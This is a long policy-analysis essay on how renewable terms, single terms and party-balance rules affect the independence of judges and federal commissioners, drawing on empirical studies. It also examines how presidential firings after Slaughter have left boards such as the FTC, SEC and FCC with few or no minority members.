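In 1789, James Madison proposed that the Comptroller of the Treasury, who would settle the government's accounts, serve for a set number of years "unless sooner removed by the President" and need the Senate's consent for each further term. As the Supreme Court recounts in a footnote to *Slaughter*, Madison wanted to make the Comptroller more dependent on the president, who could dismiss him, and on the Senate, which could refuse him another term. Congress did not adopt the plan.

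Madison's reasoning applies to any board whose members can serve again. A member who wants another term has a reason to please whoever decides whether to grant it. Staggered terms make a president wait to replace an opponent, but an opponent who hopes to be reappointed may start voting with the president long before the term ends.

The president can now dismiss FTC commissioners at any time, so control over reappointment adds little to the president's power over them. It adds more to the Senate's power, because senators have no say in dismissals but must confirm a commissioner for another term. The president can avoid that vote by leaving the commissioner in office after the term expires.

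Suppose a second term is worth *B* to a member, and voting as the appointer wants raises the chance of getting it by *d*. The member gains *d* × *B* by going along, and will do so if this is more than *c*, a measure of how much they dislike voting against their own judgment. If *B* is 10 and one vote raises the chance by five percentage points, the gain is 0.5. That might sway a member who finds the case close, but probably not one with a strong view.

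A single, non-renewable term reduces *d* to zero. Secret voting makes *d* smaller because the appointer cannot see how each member voted. A long term keeps the reward distant for most of the member's time in office. If members value a reward 10% less for each year they must wait, a second term that starts in eight years is worth 43% of one that starts now.

### Judges who need to keep their jobs

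Most of the evidence comes from courts, where judges cast many votes and the rules for staying in office vary. Gray argues in *Retention Politics in State Supreme Courts* that renewable terms give judges a strong incentive to act strategically, and that how they do so depends on who decides whether they stay.

In *Are Appointed Judges Strategic Too?*, Shepherd (2009) examined more than 28,000 state supreme court decisions from 1995 to 1998. She compared judges under other systems with those who face only a yes-or-no public vote, which about 1% of judges lose. In civil cases involving the executive branch, judges who needed a governor to reappoint them were about seven percentage points more likely to side with it. Judges who needed the legislature to reappoint them were nine points more likely to side with any government litigant.

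Shepherd controlled for each judge's ideology, the type of case and the state's politics. But the states did not change their systems during those four years, so she could not fully separate the effect of a system from other differences between states. She acknowledges, for example, that states where governors reappoint judges may have laws that defer more to the executive.

Her evidence on timing is more convincing. Judges who needed a governor's approval became about 1.6 points more likely to support the executive branch with each year that reappointment drew closer. They also became about three points less likely to strike down a state law. There is no obvious reason why a state's legal doctrine would change with the timing of a judge's term, and gratitude for the original appointment should be strongest at the start.

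Shepherd also examined judges in their last term before mandatory retirement. In states where governors reappoint judges, she no longer found a significant tendency to favor the government, and she concluded that the tendency disappears when judges have nothing more to gain. But her estimate for executive-branch cases fell only from seven points to five, and it was too imprecise to support that conclusion, since the true figure could have been zero or fourteen. In states where legislatures reappoint judges, those in their last term still favored the government, which she attributes to political loyalty.

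Kang and Shepherd (2026), in *Free to Judge Revisited*, tested whether campaign donors' influence on elected justices weakened once the justices had no further election to win. They studied 31 justices in eight states who had needed donors to keep their seats and who reached the mandatory retirement age between 2000 and 2023. For each justice's last two terms, they coded the justice's votes in cases between a business and either an individual or a government body, almost 6,900 cases in all.

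The link between business contributions and justices' votes for business was slightly weaker in their last term. In the earlier term, each additional percentage point of a justice's campaign money that came from business was associated with a 0.53-point higher chance of a vote for the business. In the last term, the figure was 0.45 points, about 15% lower. An earlier book by Kang and Shepherd compared justices in their last term with other justices and found a drop of half to two thirds.

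The newer design is better because it compares justices with themselves, and its smaller result suggests that most of the link between money and votes has little to do with reelection. Donors often support candidates who already agree with them, and those candidates keep agreeing after their last campaign. Kang and Shepherd note that many of the cases mattered only to the company involved, so money may have more influence in the cases donors care about. But this would probably lower both figures, and it does not explain why the drop between them is so small. Their book proposed a single long term for state supreme court justices, which would remove the pressure of reelection but still let donors pick their candidates.

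Voters can exert the same kind of pressure. According to LSE's *State supreme court justices are more likely to reverse death penalty sentences* (2014), justices with insecure seats tended to make popular decisions on the death penalty while they faced reelection, and were more likely to cast unpopular votes in their final terms.

### When the European Court of Human Rights changed its rule

The European Court of Human Rights is a better test, because governments changed the rule for judges who were already serving. The court hears complaints against European states and has one judge from each member state, who sits on the cases against that state. Before 2010, judges could serve again if their governments renominated them, which gave them a reason to go easy on those governments. Protocol 14, a Council of Europe treaty amendment, then introduced a single nine-year term.

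Øyvind Stiansen found that judges became significantly less likely to favor the states that had nominated them once the reform made them ineligible for another term. Because the new rule applied immediately to sitting judges, governments choosing different people cannot alone explain the change. This is the strongest evidence that renewable terms themselves affect how judges vote.

Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy (2023), in *Judicial independence and impartiality*, analyzed the judges' separate opinions, in which judges explain their own views alongside the court's judgment. After the reform, judges wrote more separate opinions, criticized their own states more often and defended them less often. They were also more likely to treat violations as systemic problems and to advise their states on how to fix them. This fits Stiansen's result, but the reform also lengthened terms from six years to nine,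 and judges may have become more willing to write separately because they had more time on the court.

Even with a single term, governments still choose whom to nominate. In *The Politics of International Judicial Appointments*, Voeten (2007) used dissents to estimate the views of judges on the same court and found that the judges differed mainly in how activist or restrained they were. A government that wants a restrained judge can look for one from the start.

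### The Appellate Body and the judicial trilemma

In May 2016, the United States blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean law professor on the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes. Its seven members served four-year terms, renewable once. Each reappointment needed a consensus of the WTO's member governments, so any one of them could block it.

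US officials objected to rulings Chang had helped to make, which they thought went beyond what was needed to settle the disputes. They did not accuse him of misconduct. The other six members of the Appellate Body warned that tying reappointment to particular rulings could damage trust in the body's independence. Any member who hoped for a second term now had a reason to consider how the US government would react to a ruling.

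A single term would have removed the threat of being denied reappointment, but it would not have kept the WTO's Appellate Body working. The United States later also blocked new appointments, and by December 2019 only one member was left, although three were needed to hear an appeal.

Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack argued in "The Judicial Trilemma" (2017) that an international court can maximize at most two of independence, accountability and transparency. Accountability means that governments have some check on judges, such as the power to refuse them another term. Transparency means that outsiders can see how each judge voted. When a court has both, judges can expect governments to punish them for unwelcome votes, so they are less independent.

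The European Court of Human Rights gave up some accountability when its judges stopped needing reappointment, though they still publish their individual views. Judges on the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) can be reappointed, but they vote in secret and publish no dissents, which makes the court less transparent.

Secrecy seems to protect members less than a single term does. Members of the WTO Appellate Body kept their individual opinions anonymous, yet the United States held one member, Chang, responsible for rulings by the panels he sat on. *Shaping the Bench* (2025), a study of all potential reappointments to the CJEU, concludes that secret voting does not stop governments from dropping judges for ideological reasons. Most judges win reappointment, so secrecy may still help some of them, but governments evidently find other ways to infer a judge's views.

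The same choice between secret votes and a single term arises on regulatory boards. FTC commissioners can be reappointed and their votes are public, so even with for-cause protection they had a reason to please the president and the Senate. Hiding their votes would make it harder for the public to notice that someone had captured the board. A single term is therefore usually the better way to protect independence on a board whose decisions people need to scrutinize.

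### What single terms cost

A board loses experience when its members cannot serve a second term, but it loses less if the single term is long. Suppose members serve six-year terms, half of them win a second term, and nobody leaves early. At a typical moment, sitting members have served an average of five years. The average would be four and a half years with single nine-year terms, but only three with single six-year terms, so a government that bans reappointment without lengthening terms loses much more experience.

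Single terms also remove a reward for good work. Hermansen and Naurin (2022) argue that renewable terms at the CJEU encourage judges to perform well and hold them to account. Without renewable terms, a member who stops doing the job properly may face no consequences for years. But in their account, governments look for judges who are both able and willing to move the law in the direction those governments want. Under such a system, a judge who works hard against a government's wishes has little prospect of reappointment, so renewal rewards agreement as well as good work.

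The more serious problem is that a member who cannot stay may try to please a future employer. A commissioner who leaves at 50 will probably need another job, and the companies the board regulates may offer the best ones. Politicians can offer jobs too. Stiansen, in *Institutional Reform and Judicial Behaviour in the European Court of Human Rights*, raised the possibility that governments could reward loyal judges with other appointments even when they could not give them a second term. The judges' votes still changed after the reform ended second terms, so such offers do not seem to have canceled its benefits there.

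The US results are weaker evidence about this danger. The justices in Kang and Shepherd's study were leaving because they had reached retirement age, and few would have been looking for a new career. A single term might do less for the independence of a younger regulator who expects to work in the industry later.

A longer term can give members more experience and reduce their need to find another job afterwards. Someone who joins a board at 56 for twelve years may retire when the term ends, and a board with longer terms has fewer members leaving for new jobs in any given year. However, a bad appointment also lasts longer. A pension that starts when the term ends would make members less dependent on finding work, provided politicians could not cut it to punish them. It would cost public money, though, and would rarely match what a large company could pay.

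Governments can also limit what members do next. US law bars Federal Reserve governors from working for a bank in the Federal Reserve System for two years after they leave, unless they have served a full term. Governors who have served a full fourteen-year term cannot be reappointed. The exemption for full terms gives governors a reason to stay, but it lets those who complete their terms go straight to a bank.

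A stricter rule would apply to everyone and cover consulting and lobbying as well as employment. If the main danger is capture by politicians, the rule would also need to cover government posts, since a ban on bank jobs does not stop a president from offering a member an ambassadorship. The wider the ban, the harder it is to recruit experts in the middle of their careers. A pension or continued salary during the ban would make recruiting them easier.

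### Loyalty to the president who made the appointment

US Supreme Court justices have life tenure and need neither a second term nor another job, yet they still seem to favor the presidents who chose them. *Supreme Court Justices' Loyalty to the President* (Epstein and Posner, 2016) analyzed the justices' votes from 1937 to 2014 and found that they voted for the government more often while the president who had appointed them was in office than under later presidents. The difference held even when a later president came from the same party, so party allegiance alone does not explain it.

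The effect was much stronger among Democratic justices. ABA Journal's *How 'loyalty effect' plays out among Supreme Court justices* quotes one possible explanation from the study, that Republican presidents may have chosen justices more for their ideological commitments, so personal loyalty had less effect on their votes. Epstein and Posner were unsure whether this was right.

Agreement, as well as gratitude, could explain the overall pattern. Presidents may choose people who agree with them on the issues of the day, and that agreement may matter less when a later president brings different issues to the Court. Either way, a ban on second terms would not remove the appointing president's advantage, because it comes from the first appointment. The advantage is also greatest while that president is still in power and could benefit from a friendly board. Staggered terms limit it by keeping some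 members chosen by earlier presidents on the board.

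## Do party-balance rules produce boards with divided views?

A party-balance rule restricts which parties a board's appointees belong to, but not their opinions. A Democratic president who has filled all the seats open to Democrats can pick a liberal Republican for the next one, and a Republican president can pick a conservative Democrat. Either can also choose an independent. If presidents usually picked people who shared their views, the rules would change the party membership of a board but do little to divide its opinions.

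Many observers thought presidents gave cross-party seats to people who shared their own views. Feinstein and Hemel quote a 1976 report for the Senate Commerce Committee on appointments to the FCC and the FTC since 1949. It concluded that neither Republican nor Democratic presidents had given these seats to "bona fide, honest-to-God" members of the other party, and that cross-party appointees typically supported the president who chose them. William Kern, one of Dwight Eisenhower's Democratic appointees to the FTC, had little claim to being a Democrat except that his father had run for vice president as one in 1908. Richard Nixon put James Quello in a Democratic seat at the FCC after Quello had given $1,100 to Nixon's reelection campaign.

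### Friendly independents

The clearest use of independents to work around a party limit was at the US Commission on Civil Rights. The commission has eight members and no regulatory power, and no more than four members may belong to one party. After two Republican members had changed their registration to independent, George W. Bush appointed two more Republicans in December 2004. Six of the eight members were then Republicans or had recently been. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel approved, reasoning that the limit depends on the other members' affiliation on the day of a new appointment.

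Presidents have rarely used independents to get around party caps on boards with real regulatory power. Feinstein and Hemel reviewed 216 cross-party appointments between 1979 and 2014 and found only seven independents, most of whom had some link to the opposition. Democratic presidents, for example, appointed three who had been aides to Republican senators. They found no president who had exceeded a party cap outright and no lawsuit that had tried to enforce one, so the loophole remains open, and it is unclear whether a court would close it.

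### What appointees' donations show

Feinstein and Hemel examined whether cross-party appointees disagreed with the presidents who chose them. In a post on the law blog Notice & Comment, they said they had expected to find presidents of both parties getting around the party-balance rules.

They identified 722 people appointed to 23 agencies from 1979 to 2014. For 578 of them, or 80%, they found a score in the political scientist Adam Bonica's database of political donations. Of these, 362 belonged to the president's party and 216 did not.

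Bonica's scores depend on who gives money to whom. An algorithm places donors close together on a line if they support similar candidates, and candidates close together if they attract similar donors. People who both give and receive donations link the two groups. The scale runs from about −2 for the most liberal donors to 2 for the most conservative, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For members of Congress, the scores correlate at 0.92 with scores based on their votes, so they seem to be a good guide to a politician's general outlook.

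The average scores of each president's appointees were as follows. The figures for Jimmy Carter cover only 1979 and 1980, and those for Barack Obama end in 2014.

| President | Same-party appointees | Cross-party appointees | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter | −0.494 | 0.301 | 0.795 |
| Reagan | 0.797 | −0.005 | 0.802 |
| George H. W. Bush | 0.846 | −0.162 | 1.008 |
| Clinton | −0.875 | 0.747 | 1.622 |
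| George W. Bush | 0.873 | −0.830 | 1.703 |
| Obama | −1.015 | 0.902 | 1.917 |

Carter's figure is based on only 20 people, and the true gap could plausibly have been anywhere from almost nothing to 1.6. Ronald Reagan's is based on 94 and is more reliable. Nearly all of the increase in the gap from Reagan to the younger Bush came from the cross-party seats. The two presidents chose Republicans with similar scores, but Reagan's Democrats were in the middle of the scale and Bush's were well on the liberal side. From 2000 to 2014, Democrats had virtually the same views whether a Republican or a Democratic president chose them, and the same was true of Republicans.

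To check whether the gap had grown only because the parties moved apart, Feinstein and Hemel also looked at senior posts outside these boards. Under Reagan and George H. W. Bush, the scores of appointees to the two kinds of post were distributed in much the same way. Under Bill Clinton, a second cluster of appointees from the other side of politics began to appear, but only on the party-balanced boards. By Obama's presidency, those boards had two clusters of almost equal size, near −1 and 1, while his other senior appointees still formed a single group close to his own position. This is the best evidence that the rules matter, because it suggests that presidents avoided appointing opponents when they were free to.

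A custom of party balance may work as well as a law. The National Labor Relations Board's statute has no party cap, but since Eisenhower's time presidents have given their own party no more than three of its five seats. The gap there was similar to the gap elsewhere, but the data include only six cross-party appointees to that board since 2000, and senators often left its seats empty.

### Why the gap grew

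Feinstein and Hemel credit partisan sorting for the divided views on these boards. In the 1970s both parties still contained liberals and conservatives. Many conservative white southerners then left the Democratic Party, and Republicans moved to the right across the country. A Democratic president who needs a Republican with experience of communications law now has few liberals to choose from, and might have to accept a less competent commissioner to get one.

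The evidence is against another possible explanation, that senators used their power to confirm appointees to insist on genuine opponents of the president. If they had, cross-party appointees should have been furthest from the president when the opposition controlled the Senate. After allowing for differences between presidents, cross-party appointees moved about 0.04 points further from the president each year, but they were about 0.2 points closer when the opposition had a Senate majority.

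Obama's presidency allowed a more direct test, because Republicans' power to block his nominees changed three times. They lost it in July 2009, when Democrats gained a sixtieth seat, and Obama's Republican appointees became slightly more liberal, as the Senate explanation predicts. But the appointees also became slightly more liberal after Republicans regained that power in February 2010, and became more conservative after November 2013, when the Senate stopped requiring 60 votes to end debate on most nominations. Only the first of these three shifts matches the explanation. However, Obama's 39 cross-party appointees were spread over six years and the largest shift was only 0.18 points, so chance could easily have produced all three.

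These tests do not rule out a role for the Senate. Opposition leaders have long recommended people for cross-party seats, and Devins and Lewis note that senators delay nominations to make presidents accept party loyalists. If presidents gradually deferred more to those leaders, the result would look like the steady trend that Feinstein and Hemel attribute to sorting.

They reply that the leaders' ideology hardly changed. Mitch McConnell, who led Senate Republicans under Obama, had a slightly less conservative score than Howard Baker, who led them under Carter, but Obama's typical Republican appointee was about 0.4 points more conservative than Carter's. However, leaders don't have to recommend people who share their views, and by one account McConnell made an unusual effort to put committed conservatives in these seats.

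How long the effect will last depends on its cause. If sorting produced it, boards will stay divided for as long as the parties do, but if it came from presidents' deference to Senate leaders, a president who stopped deferring could end it.

### Are donations a good measure of views?

A lawyer who wants a Republican seat has a reason to give money to Republicans whatever she thinks of them. Because Republican candidates became more conservative over the period, the same pattern of donations would have given her a more conservative score in 2014 than in 1980. Some of the widening gap might reflect changes in the candidates rather than in the appointees.

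Feinstein and Hemel checked whether FCC commissioners had disguised their views to win a seat. If they had, their donations should have changed after they took office, but the pattern stayed much the same from eight years before their appointment to eight years after. A third of the FCC appointees had also given to both parties, which does little to prove loyalty to one. These findings make deliberate disguise unlikely. They are weaker evidence against habitual loyalty, because a commissioner who hopes for another term or a job in a later administration has a reason to keep giving.

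Missing data could also exaggerate the gap. The 144 appointees without scores may include many who gave little or nothing, and such people may be less partisan than regular donors. The study left out nine appointees listed as independents, but they are too few to change the averages much.

A larger limitation is that the scores describe a person's general politics, not their opinions about a board's work. A Republican who wants lower taxes may agree with a Democratic president about broadcasting licenses. Two commissioners who support opposing parties may also have both worked in the industry they regulate, so a party-balance rule offers little protection against capture by that industry.

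The data also end before Donald Trump's first term. Feinstein and Hemel warned that a president could tilt a board by filling his own party's seats quickly and leaving the others empty, which a party cap does not prevent. By July 2026 the FCC had one Democrat left. Levin (2026), in *The Particular Dangers of Slaughter's Impact on the FCC*, doubted that Trump would fire her, because the commission would then fall below its quorum of three. A party-balance rule would do little to divide views on boards where presidents made few cross-party appointments, even if every such appointee were a genuine opponent.

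### Do members vote differently?

People with different politics may still vote the same way on a board. Feinstein and Hemel describe a 1964 study by Stuart Nagel and Martin Lubin of votes on seven US commissions in 1936, 1946 and 1956. Nagel and Lubin classed a decision as liberal if it favored, for example, consumers over sellers or workers over management, then compared each member's record with the average for that member's agency.

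Sixty-four percent of Democrats chosen by Republican presidents were more liberal than their agency's average, compared with 54% of those chosen by Democratic presidents. Among Republicans, the figures were 46% for those chosen by Democratic presidents and 33% for those chosen by Republican presidents.

The high figure for Democrats appointed by Republican presidents may partly reflect the comparison with conservative colleagues, beside whom even a moderate Democrat looks liberal. The same effect should have made Republicans appointed by Democratic presidents look especially conservative, but they looked less conservative than other Republicans. This suggests that Democratic presidents were finding friendly Republicans to appoint. The study is too crude to settle the matter, because its labels are debatable and the kinds of case a board hears may change with its members. A union, for example,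 may bring a more ambitious claim to a sympathetic board.

*Measuring Agency Preferences* (Ho 2010) summarizes Daniel Ho's earlier analysis of 94,693 votes by 46 FCC commissioners between 1965 and 2006. Ho used the decisions that were not unanimous and recorded whether each commissioner joined the majority, concurred separately, or dissented in part or in full. A statistical model then placed the commissioners on a line according to their patterns of disagreement. This let him compare commissioners without labeling decisions as liberal or conservative.

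Ho found that commissioners' party largely explained how they voted, and that presidents had generally not found allies in the other party to appoint. By his estimates, the most conservative commissioner was a Republican chosen by Clinton, and the three most liberal were Democrats chosen by Reagan and the two Bushes.

Since 1980, minority-party appointees had been more extreme than those from the president's party. Ho attributes this to vote-trading in the Senate and to nominees being handled in batches. Sorting alone does not explain it, because sorting would make these appointees resemble the rest of their party, not make them more extreme than it. Bargaining with senators probably contributed, at least at the FCC.

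The FCC is an unusually political agency, so its record may not apply to other boards. Ho counted 172 dissents and concurrences per commissioner at the FCC, compared with 12 at the FTC and 6 at the SEC. His method would be hard to use on most boards because they have so few disagreements.

FCC members seem to have stayed divided after 2006. Technology Policy Institute's *The Partisan FCC* reports that votes split along party lines more often under Tom Wheeler, whom Obama made chair in 2013, than under the average chair of either party since 1994. In January 2024, Communications Daily's *SCOTUS' Major Questions Doctrine Seen Driving Increased Dissent Votes at FCC* described a rise in dissents while Democrats held the majority. Republican commissioners blamed the majority for pursuing partisan issues, while administrative lawyers pointed to Supreme Court rulings that had made it easier to argue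 that an agency was exceeding its powers. Dissents can therefore increase because of a different agenda or a new legal argument, even if members' views have not changed.

### Warning Congress and the courts

One claimed benefit of a divided board is that minority members' dissents save Congress work, because lawmakers can look into the disputed decisions instead of reviewing every one. Minority members can also explain to Congress what a decision will do and how to overturn it, and their objections may help people who challenge it in court.

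*Administrative Dissents* (Jacobs, 2017) shows how specific these objections can be. An FCC commissioner argued that the commission had no legal authority for its proposed "net neutrality" rules on internet providers. A member of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission argued that the majority had misread the statute by treating a denied application as one left undecided for more than a year. A company that sued could use either argument directly in court.

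Minority members can do this only if they know what the board is doing, and the chair may withhold that information. In 2008, the staff of the Democratic majority on a House committee accused the FCC's chair, Kevin Martin, of withholding data from his fellow commissioners until 7 p.m. the day before a public vote. Martin replied that he was following the procedures of the previous 15 years. Phillips examined the powers of chairs across all federal executive-branch commissions and found that most had strong chairs. On fewer than one in five, the other members had statutory power to restrict what the chair did.

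Voting records may not show how much power a chair has. Ho asked 246 communications experts to rate the FCC's commissioners, and 78 replied. Their ratings broadly matched the voting records, but they rated Republican chairs as more conservative than the chairs' votes implied. Chairs may have shaped decisions before anyone voted, for example by setting the agenda or directing the staff. The experts may also have attributed the whole commission's decisions to the chairs.

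Some minority members may not want to object. Epstein and Posner found that Supreme Court justices favored the president who had appointed them, which suggests that cross-party appointees might feel a similar loyalty. But Ho's results make a strong effect unlikely at the FCC, where the appointing president's party was a weak predictor of how a commissioner would vote.

Members who object too often also make their dissents less useful as warnings. Suppose that ten of a board's hundred decisions exceed its legal powers. If a minority member dissents from those ten and two others, five in six dissents are justified. If the member dissents from those ten and forty others, only one in five is. Sorting has given minority members more reason to speak up, but it may also have made each objection less informative.

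Feinstein and Hemel show that presidents have put people on these boards who have a motive to object, but not that Congress or the courts catch more mistakes as a result. Congress may have little interest in catching them when the president's party controls it and likes what the board has done. A court can still act, but only if someone with the right to sue brings a case.

### Moderating the majority

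The other claimed benefit is that debate between members with different views leads to less extreme decisions. This claim rests on experiments about group polarization, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme after talking to one another. In one experiment, a group discussion strengthened Paris students' mild approval of President Charles de Gaulle and their mild dislike of the United States. This may happen because people adjust their views to please the group, or because they hear few arguments on the other side.

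The legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggested that an agency board made up entirely of one party might take a more extreme position than any of its members would have taken alone, and that a party-balance rule could prevent this. But commissioners hear opposing arguments from lawyers, lobbyists and journalists even when all their colleagues agree with them. Mixed groups also moderate their members' views less on familiar, much-debated questions than on new ones, and commissioners spend years on the same disputes.

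Studies of judges provide better evidence than student experiments. Feinstein and Hemel cite Richard Revesz's 1997 study of environmental cases in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies. He found that a judge's vote depended greatly on the other two judges on the panel. In 2006 Thomas Miles and Sunstein found that appeals judges voted along party lines far more when presidents of one party had appointed all three panel members than when the panel was mixed. Appeals courts generally assign judges to panels at random, so differences in the judges themselves are unlikely to explain the result.

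The effect may be weaker on boards. A panel of judges works together for one case or a few, while commissioners may spend years divided into the same two party groups. Judges may also moderate their decisions because a colleague's dissent could draw a higher court's attention. In that case, a board's majority would have the same reason to compromise only if it expected Congress or the courts to listen to the minority's objections. Sunstein and Miles themselves warned in 2009 that requiring mixed panels might make judges think of themselves more as partisans.

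Voting records alone cannot show whether debate moderates a board. Commissioners, who usually have their own staff and can propose alternatives, often negotiate before a formal vote. The small number of dissents at the FTC could mean that minority members won concessions, or that they saw no point in objecting. A better test would be to compare early drafts with final decisions on boards with and without a real division of views.

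## What is left of party balance when a president can fire minority members?

Minority members can dissent or argue with the majority only if they are on the board, and most party-balance rules do not guarantee them seats. The SEC's cap of three members from one party, for example, does not require anyone to occupy the other two seats.

Such a cap guarantees two outsiders on a full board, one if there is a vacancy and none if there are two. A president can therefore fire the minority members, nominate nobody to replace them and still obey the statute with a board of three allies. *Brief of Amici Curiae Professors Nicholas R. Bednar and Todd Phillips*, which the two law professors filed in *Slaughter* in November 2025, points out that no legal mechanism can compel a president to make appointments. In his first term, Donald Trump declined to restore the quorum of the Chemical Safety Board,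 which investigates industrial accidents, because he wanted to abolish the board.

### The firings since January 2025

Trump began firing Democratic board members within days of returning to office. In January 2025 he dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) and two members of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces workplace discrimination laws. He then removed Democrats from the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal, and from the FTC. He removed the Democrats on the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) later that year, and Republican members of these boards kept their seats.

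At the end of March 2025, The Washington Times (2025) reported that White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt answered "No" when asked whether Trump would appoint Democrats to such boards.

The firings took effect long before the ruling in *Slaughter*. District courts reinstated members of the NLRB and the MSPB, but the Supreme Court suspended those orders on 22 May 2025 while the government appealed (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Grants Emergency Motion on President's Removal Power*, 2025). Within two weeks of *Slaughter*, Trump also removed the members of the Election Assistance Commission, which helps states run elections. According to Turley's *Slaughter Leaves Zombie Commission* (2026), he removed them for failing to act on voter identification and security.

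The firings' effect on each board depended largely on its quorum rule. Bednar and Phillips counted seven boards that the firings left without a quorum for long periods or indefinitely. They were the NLRB, the MSPB, the EEOC, the Tennessee Valley Authority (a federal power company), the US Institute of Peace and two foreign-aid foundations. The NLRB needs three members to act. According to Levin, it issued no decisions for nearly a year after Wilcox's dismissal, while hundreds of cases waited.

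Other boards kept operating with members of only one party. The FTC could do so because its quorum shrinks with its membership. At the SEC, Trump did not have to fire anyone. Caroline Crenshaw, the last Democrat, left in January 2026 after her term had expired, and the three remaining Republicans were the most the cap allows from one party. One of them, Hester Peirce, left in October. Days earlier, the SEC had changed its quorum rule so that one commissioner could act alone if the only other one was disqualified from a matter, as Almazora (2026) reported in *Trump nominates Johnson, Levine to fill SEC's empty commission seats*. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets, has a single commissioner. The SEC and the CFTC have both been making policy on cryptocurrency.

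Four of the regulators with a limit of three members from one party had the following membership on the latest available dates.

| Board | Seats | Republicans | Democrats | Vacant | Date | Can the Republicans act alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 | June 2026 | Yes |
| SEC | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 | December 2026 | Yes |
| CFTC | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 | November 2026 | Yes |
| FCC | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | December 2026 | No, the quorum is three |

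Minority members also lose formal powers when they lose their seats. Since 1961 the FTC has been able to delegate work to an individual, but one vote fewer than a majority is enough to bring that individual's decision before the whole commission. On a full board that is two votes, which the minority party would normally have. President John F. Kennedy told Congress that this rule preserved the bipartisan idea behind the agency. The rule remains, but the commission no longer has any Democrats who could use it.

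Democratic presidents could do the same. Bednar and Phillips point out that Joe Biden removed officials from the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises on agency procedure.

### Why the FCC still has a Democrat

The FCC's law sets a fixed quorum of three, so its two Republicans cannot adopt a rule without Anna Gomez, the remaining Democrat. The chair, Brendan Carr, can still do a good deal through staff. Levin notes that one of the agency's bureaus approved a television merger that exceeded the national limit on station ownership. But changing the limit itself requires a commission vote. In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court also prevented boards from using delegation to get around a statutory quorum.

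In August 2026 Trump nominated Danielle Thumann Severs, an adviser to Carr, for the third Republican seat. He left the minority seat vacant, according to Law360's *Trump Pick Sets Stage For More Fights Over FCC's Power*. If the Senate confirms her, the three Republicans will be a quorum by themselves, and Trump will be able to fire Gomez without stopping the commission's work (Mollenkamp, 2026, *FCC pick advanced by Senate Commerce after Democratic boycott*).

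The FCC can act without any minority members because its quorum is no larger than its cap on members from one party. If it needed four members to act, at least one would have to come from outside the largest party. This would protect the minority's place on the board, but it would also let either the minority or the president stop the board from acting.

Levin thinks a company might challenge the rulings of an all-Republican FCC. The statute limits each party to a bare majority of the commission's "full membership". If that phrase means the currently serving members, a three-member commission could have at most two Republicans. The phrase more naturally means all five seats, and Levin does not expect such a lawsuit to succeed. But he argues that even a losing case would probably force supporters of full presidential control to clarify the limits of that power.

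### Are the caps constitutional?

*Slaughter* concerned a president's power to fire board members, while a party cap limits whom a president may appoint. Cooley's *Supreme Court Expands Presidential Authority Over Independent Federal Agencies* therefore concludes that the ruling does not itself end the SEC's party-balance rule. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), an NPR report, describes the decision as effectively ending the requirement that the FTC be bipartisan. Both descriptions are fair, because the cap remains law but no longer keeps members of the other party on the board.

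Objections to the caps predate *Slaughter*. A 1989 Justice Department memorandum objected to the caps as an intrusion on the president's power of appointment. In 2015, Krotoszynski and his coauthors objected to combining caps with removal protection. That objection is now much weaker, because a president who appoints an opponent can dismiss them the next day.

Sharfman and Morgan, in *The President Is Not Required to Appoint Officers of the Opposing Party*, make an argument that does not depend on removal protection. They reason that if Congress cannot limit whom the president fires, it cannot bar the president from appointing members of a party. They wrote before *Slaughter* and correctly predicted its outcome. The majority in that case wrote that neither Congress nor the courts may "saddle" a president with people he cannot work with, which is useful to their argument.

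A cap on the number of members from one party does not force a president to appoint anyone, because the president can leave the seat empty. This makes caps a weak protection but also easier to defend in court.

*Constitutional Institutional Equilibrium*, Spitalnick's reply to Sharfman and Morgan, starts from the text of the Constitution, which gives some powers, such as pardoning, to the president alone but makes appointments a joint responsibility with the Senate. Congress has also set qualifications for office since the First Congress, which required the attorney general to be "learned in the law". Later Congresses required the surgeon general to hold a professional license and the head of the federal disaster agency to have relevant expertise. Spitalnick sees a party cap as another such qualification.

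The comparison is imperfect because legal training helps show whether a person can do the job, and party membership usually does not. A cap can also make an eligible Republican ineligible just because another Republican took office. Spitalnick answers that Congress may want the commission as a whole to include certain perspectives, given its "quasi-legislative and quasi-judicial" work. That phrase comes from *Humphrey's Executor*, which the Supreme Court has now overruled. His argument from text and history is less weakened by *Slaughter*. If the Court accepts that Congress may define an office, a cap interferes with the president much less than a ban on dismissal did.

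Trump has not tried to exceed the party caps at the SEC or the FCC. His current nominees would bring the Republicans on each commission to three, the legal maximum. But his administration could decide to disregard a cap without asking a court first. In August 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of the Foreign Service Grievance Board's Oversight Authority* (2026) advised that the State Department could decline to enforce provisions giving that board the final say over diplomats' complaints. The Justice Department could give similar advice about a party cap it considered unconstitutional, although the opinion did not concern party balance.

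### Who could sue?

Federal courts hear a case only from someone with standing, which requires a concrete injury that the court can remedy. Slaughter could sue over her firing because she had lost her job and salary. A Democrat whom the president never nominated has no such injury, because the law didn't entitle them to the seat. Leaving the seat empty doesn't break the party cap either, so a court would have nothing to enforce.

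Sharfman and Morgan argue that even if a president appointed a fourth Republican to the SEC and the Senate agreed, a company under investigation would have to prove that the board's party balance had harmed it. They say it would be almost impossible to show that five Republicans had treated the company differently than three Republicans and two Democrats would have.

This probably overstates the difficulty. New Process Steel challenged an NLRB decision against it on the ground that only two members had taken part, and it won without proving that a third would have changed the result. A company penalized by the SEC could similarly argue that a commissioner who voted against it held office unlawfully. Its case would be stronger if that vote had been decisive.

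People who want courts to strike down party-balance rules also have trouble establishing standing. In 1993 a federal appeals court declined to decide a challenge to the Federal Election Commission's party limit, because the president might have appointed the same members without the limit.

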